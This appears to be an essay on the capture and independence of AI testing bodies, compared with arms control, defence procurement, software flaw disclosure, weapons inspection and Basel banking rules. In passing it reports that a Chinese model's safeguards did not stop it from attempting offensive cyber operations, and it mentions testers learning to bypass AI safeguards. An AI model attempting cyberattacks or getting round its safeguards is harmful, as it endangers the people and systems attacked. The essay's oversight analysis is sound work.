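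Meanwhile, the centre's work was becoming harder for outsiders to see. In May the department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury and two security agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported a week later that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order.

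A detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals do the same, which is a serious argument for secrecy. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted that the security agencies should be involved, but he also asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible, because open findings help other researchers (Budd, 2026). Budd belongs to the president's party, which suggests that the objection to the pause wasn't simply partisan.

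Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) states that the centre has stopped publishing its research. That claim is too broad. The centre assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal's report. NIST also lists a July assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, done jointly with the British institute, and new guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. But NIST's list has no reports on American models like the two that the American and British testers published together in late 2024, one on an Anthropic model and one on an OpenAI model.

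Fear of helping attackers doesn't explain this pattern well. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so a published weakness in it is at least as easy to exploit as one in an American model. The administration may want to publicise the faults of foreign competitors. A more innocent explanation is that the centre can test a downloadable model without signing an agreement that limits what it may publish. Neither reason explains Khanna's other complaint, that the centre's latest assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The administration's own AI plan had asked for that research.

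In November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The month before, Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders report to him and Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Some critics feared that the centre's findings could be softened to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more influence and money. By August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support, so not every developer wanted it to be weak.

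### The British institute

The British institute appointed more former AI company staff to senior posts. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked on governance at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind. In 2025 the institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but far below what a leading developer can pay.

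Staff have also moved from the testing bodies to AI companies. Tomek Korbak left the institute to join OpenAI, which fired him in October 2026 in the dispute over contacts with evaluators. There appears to be no public count of where the institute's other former staff have gone, so outsiders can't tell whether his move was typical.

In July 2026 Transformer reported that the institute had almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts the funding ratio at about eight to one. The ratios differ mostly because the Associated Press counts only the centre's regular $10 million a year, while Transformer adds half of a two-year $10 million loan. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

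| | American centre | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | About $80 million to $90 million |
| Power to compel a test | None | None |
| Access to unreleased models | With the developer's consent | With the developer's consent |
| Published findings in 2026 | Assessments of Chinese models; reported pause on model reviews from June | Vulnerabilities listed in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents; joint assessment of Kimi K3 |

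OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The American testers may have found some and reported them privately. Transformer, which pointed out the difference, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that supports work on AI safety and so may favour strong testing bodies, but readers can check the companies' documents.

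Published criticism is evidence against capture, because testers who wanted to please a developer would have less reason to look hard for faults. How strong that evidence is depends on how much the criticism harms the company. An observer might start by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the institute is captured. If a captured institute would get faults into a company's document 30 per cent of the time, and an impartial one 90 per cent of the time, finding faults there should lower the observer's estimate to about 8 per cent.

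But a company may be happy to list faults it has already fixed, since they make its testing look thorough. If a captured institute would therefore get faults listed seven times in ten, the estimated chance that the institute is captured should fall only to about 16 per cent. The best evidence of independence would be the institute's own account of a fault that the company disputed or that delayed a launch.

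The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. This is weaker evidence about whether Western developers have captured the testing bodies, because the model's developer, Moonshot AI, is a Chinese rival of the companies that British and American testers have worked for.

### Why the two bodies differ

The British body had more leaders from developers than the American one and published more criticism of American models. If hiring from developers were enough to silence a testing body, one would expect the opposite, but two bodies are far too few to establish a pattern. Comparing the American centre before and after it was instructed in June 2026 to pause public reports is more useful. Christiano was head of AI safety there throughout, so his background can't explain the change. Some of his colleagues had left by then, but the pause was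 reportedly ordered from above rather than chosen by the testers.

Both testing bodies are also close to political leaders. At the time of Transformer's comparison, Leung was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the British institute's interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Transformer treats these links as a source of influence, since the institute works with other agencies and contributes to regulation. Critics in Washington worry about such closeness because the White House had already removed one director of the American centre and restricted what it could publish.

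British ministers could do the same. No statute protects the institute, and the government has decided to disband the department it belongs to. The institute's record so far may be due as much to ministers' restraint as to its design.

The two governments also have different interests. Most of the leading developers are American, so a harsh British report mainly embarrasses foreign companies, while a harsh American one embarrasses companies that the administration has promised to help. Google DeepMind is based in London, so evaluating it would test the British institute's independence better than evaluating OpenAI or Anthropic. The American government also buys AI models and was in open conflict with one of the companies selling them. The British institute could have found more faults simply because it had more people looking.

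The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a US House committee considered in June 2026, would write the centre's present role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST and put it in charge of licensing private auditors. Under the draft, developers of the most advanced models would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

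Some lawmakers have also discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or War departments, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish. A president could still replace the director for having worked at a particular company, or keep reports secret, unless the statute limited the grounds for removal and required publication.

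None of these changes would by itself give the testers a right to see an unreleased model, and the British institute has no such right either. A developer can offer a model for only a short time, withhold the version without safeguards, or exclude systems that only its own staff use. Honest testers could then report accurately only on what they had seen. Both bodies could publish, for each major model, what access they asked for, what they received and how long they had, which would show these limits and at least make a developer's refusal public.

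## Arms control scientists, defence officials and security specialists

The American and British AI testing bodies date only from late 2023, so their history is too short to show what happens when a small group of people spends whole careers building, advising on and overseeing a dangerous technology. Nuclear weapons, defence procurement and computer security have decades of records. These fields are only analogies for AI, but their records include several cases of someone breaking a shared rule, and AI has had few of those so far.

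### Experts with a common cause

Political scientists call a circle of experts that shapes policy an epistemic community. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging whether a claim is true, and a policy aim. They needn't be scientists or have the same training.

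AI safety researchers meet some of these conditions better than others. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, for example, agreed about the danger of AI but not about how to respond to it.

In Haas's account, such a group gains influence when leaders face a problem they don't understand, such as how to prevent a kind of war that nobody has fought, and turn to specialists. The specialists explain how causes lead to effects, and the leaders use this to work out their country's interests. If some of the specialists then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view becomes part of the routine and can outlast the leaders who first asked for it.

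Much the same process could produce cultural capture if the specialists had learned their view of the problem from the industry. Haas's definition doesn't require a community's beliefs to be correct or good for the public. He warns that shared understandings can have serious unintended consequences, and cites research on the faith in offensive warfare that preceded the First World War.

Experts also have less influence where powerful interests are at stake. Haas concedes that the distribution of power between states strongly affects how far governments follow expert networks. In the same journal issue, John Ikenberry studied the economic settlement after the Second World War and found that experts could agree only on matters removed from the main political fights. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later research focuses narrowly on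 scientists and on single cases. Such research can show how experts changed a policy, but not how often they try and fail.

### How arms control ideas entered government

Experts were well placed to influence nuclear strategy. Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) argues that, because no nuclear war had happened, leaders' expectations about one depended on theories and models from a community of American experts. It also argues that this community played a key part in creating the idea of arms control that other countries came to share.

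The experts held that two enemies could have a common interest in limiting certain weapons, even while each kept enough to destroy the other. They came to see missile defences as especially dangerous because a country can respond cheaply to a rival's defences by adding warheads, which speeds up the arms race.

Missile defences can also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and could destroy 700 of the other's in a surprise attack. Without defences, the 300 survivors would devastate the attacker, so neither side gains by striking first. If each side could also shoot down 300 missiles, the attacker might escape retaliation, and both sides would have a reason to strike first.

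Some of the people who developed these ideas took them into government. Morton Halperin wrote *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) with the economist Thomas Schelling, joined the Defense Department in 1966, and helped prepare the American position for talks with the Soviet Union. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who had advised on missiles, met Soviet scientists in Moscow in 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

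### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Wiesner's Moscow meeting was one of the Pugwash Conferences, which had brought together scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries since 1957. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, a history based on Russian archives and interviews, concludes that such contacts at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani checks that argument step by step for the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

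The evidence that American scientists persuaded Soviet ones is fairly strong. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical of the American case against missile defence. He was more sympathetic later that year, after more informal meetings, and two American scientists who had met him before and after thought the meetings were the reason. Soviet scientists could have read the same arguments in American journals, but the journals discussed American interests. In person, people they had come to trust could explain why limits on missile defence would also make the Soviet Union safer.

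There is less evidence that the Soviet scientists then persuaded their leaders. Several had connections to Leonid Brezhnev and his prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, but hardly any record survives of what the scientists told them. The leadership did take notice in 1967 when a senior scientist and a military official in the Soviet delegation disagreed about missile defence. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of a Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash.

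The timing is consistent with the scientists' influence. At a summit in New Jersey in June 1967, Kosygin rejected a proposal from President Johnson's government to limit missile defence. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two defensive sites for each side, and the Soviet Union accepted the principle at once. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty in May 1972, which allowed each country two sites. A later agreement cut this to one.

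But Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms control success, and they may have decided that their own defences would never work, in which case they gave up little by accepting limits. They used the American scientists' arguments in the negotiations, perhaps only to make a deal easier. In *Organizational Politics and Change in Soviet Military Policy*, Kaufman explains the decision by how the military organisations involved worked.

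Rani thinks it about equally likely that the scientists' warnings were crucial and that the leaders would have signed without them. As one reader objected, even odds are weak support for Rani's conclusion that unofficial talks can have very large effects. Another reader worried about choosing a case because it had succeeded. Rani replied that the study was meant to find out how much such talks can achieve at best, which is reasonable but leaves their typical effect unknown.

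On the American side, *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) gives much more weight to military advantage. Nixon wanted missile defences, and his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed a system with a dozen sites. In August 1969 the first phase passed the Senate only because the vice-president broke a 50–50 tie. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, concluded that Congress wouldn't soon pay for the rest, so they began to favour strict limits that would hold the Soviet Union to the same low level.

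When Congress later seemed more willing to pay, Laird and Packard regretted the offer and pressed for four American bases for every Soviet one. They failed, but the treaty allowed American research to continue and let either side withdraw. Laird and Packard saw it as a way to hold back Soviet defences until the United States could build better ones. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted limits for the same reasons as the scientists. Both groups could accept the same treaty, so its text can't show whose reasons mattered more.

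The two explanations also overlap, because scientists had helped create the opposition in Congress that changed Laird's mind. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, physicists who had worked on nuclear weapons, criticised missile defence in *Scientific American* in 1968, and other former weapons scientists testified against Nixon's plan the following year. Their experience of building weapons made it hard to dismiss them as naive. But if Laird had seen no advantage in holding the Soviet Union back, the administration might have kept fighting for all twelve sites.

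The treaty probably improved relations between the two governments more than it slowed the arms race. Rani points out that neither country was about to build a defence against a full-scale attack, and that the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly.

Soviet scientists again opposed missile defence after President Reagan announced his Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for defences in space, in 1983. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* describes how Roald Sagdeev, a Soviet physicist, led studies that recommended cheap countermeasures instead of a Soviet copy of the system. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, finds that disarmament advocates had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy in the 1980s but became less effective after 1989, even as they gained more freedom. A likely reason is that advisers could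 at first change policy by persuading a few powerful leaders, but later had to persuade many more people.

### Former officials at defence contractors

The history of the arms control scientists is of little use for understanding capture by industry, because they were mostly trying to limit weapons, not sell them. Defence procurement is more relevant, because the Pentagon buys weapons from companies that employ its former staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2021 that 14 large contractors had 37,032 employees in 2019 who had left the Defense Department since 2014. Of these, 1,718 had been senior officials or acquisition officials, who help decide what the department buys.

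Unlike the Revolving Door Project's list of former Biden officials, this count can be compared with the total number of officials who left. Over the same years, 100,660 senior and acquisition officials left the department, and 1.7 per cent of them were working for one of the 14 companies, compared with 2.5 per cent of everyone else who left. The officials with most influence over contracts were therefore slightly less likely than their colleagues to work at these companies. The count leaves out smaller contractors, and it would miss anyone who took a job at one of the 14 and left it before 2019.

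An earlier report, GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2008), also examined what the former officials were working on. The GAO found that 52 contractors employed 2,435 former senior and acquisition officials in 2006, almost two-thirds of them at seven companies. At least 422 could have worked on contracts related to their former agencies, and at least nine on the same contracts they had overseen or made decisions about. The GAO had not designed its survey to find violations, and it accepted that each assignment could be justified. A company might want a former officer on a radar project simply because she knows how crews use radar.

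Those nine cases deserve the closest look, but they would show capture only if the officials had made worse decisions for the public because of the company's influence. The totals also do not show whether the revolving door has slowed. GAO's *DOD Revolving Door* (1989) found about 6,600 former officers and civilian employees at contractors in 1986 and 1987. That is more than the later counts of senior and acquisition officials, but far fewer than the 37,032 former staff of all ranks in 2019. The three reports also covered different companies, and the 1989 report counted only people with industrial security clearances.

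In *March of the Four-Stars* (2023), William Hartung and Dillon Fisher of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, looked at retired four-star generals and admirals. Of the 32 who had retired since June 2018, 26 (about 81 per cent) had gone to work for the arms industry. Hartung and Fisher defined this work broadly, including lobbying, consulting and jobs at investment firms with defence holdings, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the GAO's 1.7 per cent.

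Still, a junior officer who sees that most four-star officers end up in the industry may reasonably expect the same if she reaches that rank. Whether this makes her easier on contractors depends on what the contractors reward. The Quincy figures don't show what any of the 26 officers decided while in uniform.

In *The Value of the Revolving Door* (2014), Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser used share prices to estimate the value of these moves to companies. They studied six presidents' appointees to Defense Department posts that required Senate approval. When the government announced it was appointing someone from a company, the company's shares tended to rise more than market movements would predict. The rise was larger for top posts and for less expected appointments. Shares also rose when companies hired former officials.

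Close competitors' shares did not rise, so investors seem to have expected a benefit for the particular company rather than just larger defence budgets. But investors can be wrong, and a share price doesn't show where a benefit will come from. An official who used to work for a company might steer contracts to it, or she might explain the department's needs more clearly, so that the company makes better bids. Only the first would necessarily be bad for the public. A researcher would have to track the prices and quality of later contracts to tell the two apart.

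The Pentagon is almost the only American customer for a bomber or a submarine, so it can punish a contractor by refusing to buy. The case of Darleen Druyun, an Air Force official who favoured Boeing, shows the strength and the limits of that power. Michael Sears, Boeing's finance chief, discussed a job with her while she was still overseeing the company's contracts. Boeing later hired her, then fired them both in 2003, and both went to prison. In 2006 the company paid $615 million to settle federal claims over the Druyun case and its use of a rival's documents.

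Yet Boeing remained one of the Pentagon's main suppliers, and in 2011 it won the contract for the Air Force's new tanker aircraft, the same kind of plane covered by the lease that Druyun had inflated. By the Defense Department's count, mergers since the 1990s had cut its main aerospace and defence contractors from 51 to five. A buyer with so few suppliers can punish individuals more easily than companies. A government that depended on a handful of AI developers would have the same difficulty.

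Criminal law also reaches only bargains that a prosecutor can prove. Sears and Druyun had discussed a specific job at a specific time. No court could have convicted an officer who had simply come to share a contractor's view of what the Air Force needed.

### Rules for reporting software flaws

Computer security specialists developed a norm that can penalize very large companies. When somebody finds a flaw in a widely used program, criminals may find it too, so customers need a repair quickly. In 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. The Pentagon's research agency then paid for a response team at Carnegie Mellon University, which collected reports of flaws and passed them to the companies responsible.

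Researchers complained that companies often left these flaws unrepaired because their customers didn't know about them. From 1993 many researchers published their findings in full on a mailing list called Bugtraq. This embarrassed companies into acting, but it also informed criminals. Researchers and companies gradually moved towards a compromise in which the finder tells the company privately and publishes after a deadline. The Carnegie Mellon team adopted a 45-day limit in 2000. In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in its own and other companies' software, with a 90-day limit.

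No government imposed these deadlines. In 2002 two security specialists, Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal, submitted draft rules to the internet's main technical standards body, but withdrew them after members objected that the subject lay outside its work. The practice also spread as people changed jobs. Katie Moussouris, who had worked for a security consultancy, started Microsoft's first programme to reward outsiders who reported flaws. She helped edit the international standard on disclosure published in 2014, and two years later helped the Pentagon set up its own rewards programme.

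In January 2015 Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release a fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that this put customers at risk, and a short delay might well have served those customers better. But a deadline that any company could extend by asking would put little pressure on companies.

Disclosing software flaws seems to pressure companies to fix them. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

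A researcher can enforce this norm alone, because she has the evidence and can impose the penalty by publishing that evidence. She doesn't need other employers to shun anybody, though it helps if one of them will hire her afterwards. In 2005 Michael Lynn resigned from a security company to speak at a conference about a weakness in Cisco's equipment. Cisco took him to court, but Juniper, one of its main rivals, hired him within months.

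An evaluator embedded at an AI developer is in a weaker position than an independent security researcher. The researcher can give a company a deadline to fix a flaw and publish once it passes, whether or not the company agrees. OpenAI has asked its evaluators for similar time to fix problems, but an evaluator who has promised confidentiality can't publish what the company redacts, however long she waits. Outsiders who find a fault in an AI model already on sale have more freedom to set a deadline.

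The norm constrains researchers much less than it constrains companies. A researcher who publishes a flaw too soon may lose her colleagues' respect, but no professional body can expel her from the field. If she secretly sells the flaw to a government instead, she may earn far more than the company would have paid her, and her colleagues may never find out.

### American intelligence staff in the Emirates

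In January 2019 Reuters reported that more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives had done paid work on a secret surveillance project for the United Arab Emirates. Its targets included suspected terrorists, but also rival governments, journalists and human rights activists. CyberPoint, a Maryland contractor, initially ran the project under a US State Department licence. Around the start of 2016 the Emirates moved it to a local company, DarkMatter, and some of the Americans went too.

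Lori Stroud, who had worked for the National Security Agency, told Reuters that she turned against the project after discovering that it was also spying on Americans. American intelligence agencies have strict rules about spying on their own citizens, and she had carried that standard to a foreign employer. But she had kept working there while knowing about some of the other targets. The standards that professionals bring from one job to the next may be narrower than the public would want.

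In September 2021 the US Justice Department announced an agreement with three former managers of the project, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke. Prosecutors had charged them with breaking export controls and computer crime laws. Under American law, their work was a defence service that needed a licence, and they had continued without one after moving to the Emirati company. The men agreed to pay $1,685,000 between them, cooperate with investigators, and accept limits on their future work and a lifetime ban on holding American security clearances. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms.

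The clearance ban barred them from much of the work that intelligence agencies had trained them to do, but it didn't bind private employers. ExpressVPN, an online privacy company, kept Gericke as its chief information officer. It said it had known the main facts of his career before hiring him, and that his experience helped it protect customers. As in the earlier example of the manager who hid failed safety tests, a single employer willing to employ the person can remove much of the penalty.

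The danger in this case came from a skill that could serve any employer, not from the capture of an American regulator. A government tester who learns to bypass an AI model's safeguards would have a similar skill to sell, so rules that cover only jobs at the companies she tested would miss part of the risk.

### Secrecy and rival states

A security researcher could penalize a company by publishing findings about it, and a court could jail an official who used her contracts for personal gain. Arms control experts had no comparable power over a colleague who rejected their views, because the government controlled access to nuclear secrets. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, advised against a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance after hearings in which the charges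 included his opposition to that bomb.

Many physicists then shunned Edward Teller, who had testified against Oppenheimer. But Teller kept his clearance, went on to direct a weapons laboratory, and in the 1980s encouraged Reagan to pursue missile defence. His colleagues were punishing him for turning on another scientist, not for his views on weapons, and even this punishment had little effect on his career while the government wanted his help.

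Soviet scientists had even less freedom. They could lose their places at Pugwash for contradicting their government too openly, but Western scientists would stop trusting them if they only repeated its line. According to Physics Today's review of Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*, institutions in both countries also tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs. The arms control network could persuade governments, but it couldn't compel them or its own members.

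The rival governments had more power to enforce the treaty than the scientists who had argued for it. Each could watch the other's large radars and missile sites by satellite, and could build more weapons if the other cheated. In the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. But either state could also legally withdraw from the treaty, and the United States did so in 2002.

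AI developers, like rival states, want to know whether their competitors are cutting corners. They can see a competitor's products and perhaps its largest data centres, but they can't see from outside whether it skipped a safety test. Somebody has to go inside to find out, as international weapons inspectors do when satellite pictures aren't enough.

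## International inspectors and financial standard-setters

International weapons inspectors have to understand weapons production, and most people who do have worked for governments that made weapons or for companies that handle the same materials. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states have destroyed their chemical weapons and that chemical plants aren't producing new ones. Its founding treaty forbids inspectors to seek or accept instructions from any government, but inspectors have careers before they join, and most will need another job when they leave.

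### The seven-year limit for chemical weapons inspectors

The OPCW describes itself as a non-career organisation. In 1999 its member states limited most staff to seven years of service, according to OPCW (2003), and its staff regulations rule out permanent contracts. The treaty calls for recruiting from as wide a geographical area as possible, and rotation opens posts to people from more countries. It also brings in people with recent experience and stops a group of long-serving officials from treating the organisation as their own.

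The limit is a weak defence against influence from the chemical industry because everyone it covers must find other work. An inspector in her sixth year has good reason to think about which companies and ministries are hiring.

The limit also makes inspectors less experienced. If inspectors arrive at a steady rate, all stay for seven years, and take two years to learn the job (the two years is an invented figure), the average inspector has served three and a half years and 29 per cent are still learning. If they stayed for 25 years, only 8 per cent would still be learning. The problem has probably grown since 2023, when the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile, because new recruits have fewer chances to learn from real weapons.

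The member states have kept the limit but loosened it at least five times.

| Year | Exception |
|---|---|
| 2003 | The director-general may extend some contracts beyond seven years |
| 2011 | Staff needed for inspecting weapons destruction may serve up to ten years, until April 2016 |
| 2014 | Former inspectors may return for up to three years, after at least a year away |
| 2023 | Up to ten staff may stay for as many as three extra years |
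| 2025 | Former staff may return for a second seven-year term, in no more than 20 posts at a time |

The exceptions had tight conditions at first. Under OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2014), the director-general could rehire a former inspector only if no other qualified candidate with relevant experience was available, and rehired people could make up no more than a fifth of all inspectors. By 2019, member states considered rehiring important for keeping the necessary expertise (OPCW, 2019). In OPCW (2023), they accepted that the tenure policy might limit how well staff could do their work.

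Some states still resisted a general right to rehire. Gordon and Ward Neiman (2023), in *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy*, describe five meetings at which most delegations supported modest changes, but some feared that rehiring former staff would further disadvantage under-represented regions. The fear was reasonable, because former staff come disproportionately from countries that already had people in the organisation. The states agreed on extensions that year but left rehiring out.

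They accepted it in March 2025, subject to a review in 2027. Under the decision (OPCW, 2025), a returning employee should normally have been away for three years. The decision sets no condition on where she works in the meantime. She could spend those years at a chemical company and then come back to inspect the industry. The organisation would have to rely on its ordinary conflict-of-interest rules to keep her away from her former employer's plants.

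### Nuclear inspectors and staff on loan from governments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its tenure rules are more flexible. IRENA's *Report of the Director-General Staff Tenure Policy* (2021) quotes a 1993 notice under which professional staff normally serve five years and at most seven. But the agency can offer a longer contract to someone whose work needs continuity, and renew it until retirement. Staff who win an unrelated post in another division start a new term.

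The option of a longer contract lets the IAEA keep an inspector who has spent years learning one country's nuclear programme. It also gives her managers more power over her, since she has a reason to please whoever decides whether she gets one.

IRENA, an intergovernmental agency for renewable energy, collected these rules because its own limit would have forced it to replace its entire staff within ten years. It estimated that longer service for professional staff would save $4.2 million out of $186.5 million over the decade. This was only about 2 per cent, so the case for change rested mainly on keeping knowledge. IRENA's director-general was arguing for the change and so had a reason to stress the loss of knowledge.

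Governments also lend specialists to the IAEA, which calls them cost-free experts because it doesn't pay their salaries. The United States has supported the agency's inspection work with money, equipment and people since 1977. A national laboratory may employ the only engineers who can build a particular measuring instrument, and the IAEA could rarely match their pay. But most countries that can afford to lend experts are rich, and the experts expect to return to the governments that lent them.

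A similar argument arose at the United Nations, where developing countries complained that officers on loan from richer governments filled many of the posts in the peacekeeping department. In 1997 the General Assembly told the UN to phase out most such unpaid staff.

The worst damage from such staff loans came in Iraq. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM had few employees. Governments lent it most of its inspectors, kept paying them, and supplied intelligence, which allowed UNSCOM to start work within months. It supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons, and in 1995 Iraq admitted under questioning by UNSCOM that it had made biological weapons.

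From 1996 UNSCOM also eavesdropped on Iraqi security units to find out how they were hiding weapons. Some of these units guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were useful to anyone who wanted to attack him. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to spy on Iraq for its own purposes. The Washington Post reported that some of this spying happened without UNSCOM's knowledge.

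Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and now other governments had grounds to believe it. UNSCOM had withdrawn its inspectors in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and they never returned. The spying was one reason, because it made UNSCOM almost impossible to defend as a neutral body. Iraq had also already stopped cooperating, and the Security Council was divided over sanctions.

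A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. Blix's inspectors were UN employees paid from Iraqi oil revenue. He accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that it flow only one way, to the inspectors. Inspectors might still have felt loyal to their own countries, but their governments no longer paid them and could not order them home.

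UN-style employment gives the head of an organisation less protection. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the OPCW's director-general, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani believed the real reason was that he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which might have complicated the case for war. Member states voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages. If Bustani was right, this was political control by a state, which no rule on junior inspectors' contracts would have prevented.

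### Who wrote the Basel rules

Bank regulators get much of their expertise from banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes international standards that have no legal force until countries adopt them. Its 2004 accord, Basel II, let large banks measure many of their own risks.

Under the earlier rules, a bank that lent $100 million to an ordinary company needed at least $8 million of capital, which absorbs losses. Under Basel II, a large bank could ask its supervisor for permission to use its own estimate of how likely the borrower was to default. If its estimates halved the official measure of risk, it needed only $4 million. A bank that was too optimistic could therefore lend more while holding less capital against each loan.

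Seabrooke and Tsingou (2021), in *Revolving Doors in International Financial Governance*, argue that careers partly explain why supervisors agreed to this. They identified 37 people whom reports named as involved in developing Basel II, and classified each person's jobs between 1971 and 2011 as policymaking, financial markets or academia (which included law). Twenty-four of them had moved between these fields, mostly between policymaking and markets.

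For comparison, Seabrooke and Tsingou traced 140 International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff who assessed countries' financial systems. The IMF staff had gone through the revolving door an average of 0.75 times each, about half the Basel group's average of 1.54.

In Seabrooke and Tsingou's account, people with such careers came to agree on what a competent regulator should know. They highly valued skill with banks' risk models and gave little attention to closer supervision or less mathematical ways of judging risk. Treating regulation as risk management also benefited both sides, because supervisors gained status from working with sophisticated banks and the banks gained freedom. One former head of the Basel Committee told Seabrooke and Tsingou that people followed the mandate of whichever institution employed them, but their thinking about finance changed very little.

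Seabrooke and Tsingou call this intellectual capture. The group resembles an epistemic community, like the experts who shaped arms control, except that many of its members' ideas came from the industry they were regulating. This counts as cultural capture if it also turned policy away from the public interest. That may well have happened with Basel II, since they consider its approach to risk a key part of the failures behind the 2007–09 crisis.

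The careers alone can't prove that movement caused the rules. The researchers left out many regulators who represented only their national positions, and those people may have moved less. There is also only one accord, so nobody can compare it with one that less mobile people wrote. Seabrooke and Tsingou add that a policymaker is unlikely to support rules that would trouble her after she joins a bank, but this rent-seeking hypothesis can't be tested with a list of jobs. The IMF staff moved half as often, yet they used the Basel standards in their own assessments, so an established idea can spread without the revolving door.

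Lall (2009) also uses regulatory capture to explain why Basel II failed, but stresses timing. Lall argues that large international banks had an advantage because they reached the Committee before smaller banks and other interests had organised. This explanation doesn't depend on people moving between banks and regulators.

Kevin Young tested the capture claim by comparing what banks asked for with what they got. *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young 2010) examined banks' 1998–2004 lobbying campaigns over Basel II. *Transnational regulatory capture* (Young 2012) concluded that banks had extensive access to the Basel Committee but that access did not always bring influence.

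The accord contains examples of both outcomes. Banks wanted the Committee to accept models that calculated the risk of their whole loan portfolio. It refused, and let them supply estimates only for its own formula. Banks also objected to a new capital charge for operational risk, such as fraud or computer failure. The Committee kept the charge but cut its intended share of total capital from 20 per cent to 12. In 2003 the Committee made a larger concession, agreeing that banks need not hold capital against losses they already expected and had provided for. After the crisis, it added limits on total borrowing and requirements for ready cash, despite strong industry opposition.

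These defeats are evidence that banks did not control the Committee, but weaker evidence against intellectual capture, because the Committee could reject a bank's preferred model and still assume that banks' own estimates were the right starting point. A researcher using Young's approach can detect demands that regulators refused, but would miss alternatives that neither side proposed.

But a theory that is consistent with every defeat for the industry is hard to disprove, and Carpenter and Moss's test requires a claim that evidence could overturn. A researcher could look at how individual members argued inside the Committee. If members who had worked in banks supported banks' own estimates no more strongly than career supervisors did, the revolving door would be a poor explanation.

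The knowledge people carry between finance and regulation may also have little to do with trading. *In and out of revolving doors in European Union financial regulatory authorities* (2021) finds that those who move repeatedly have usually worked in law, policy and government affairs, rather than as traders or sales team leaders. They can explain how rules work and how to change them, but are less likely to know how a new financial product might fail, the knowledge that usually justifies hiring from industry.

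### Adam Farkas's move to a bank lobby

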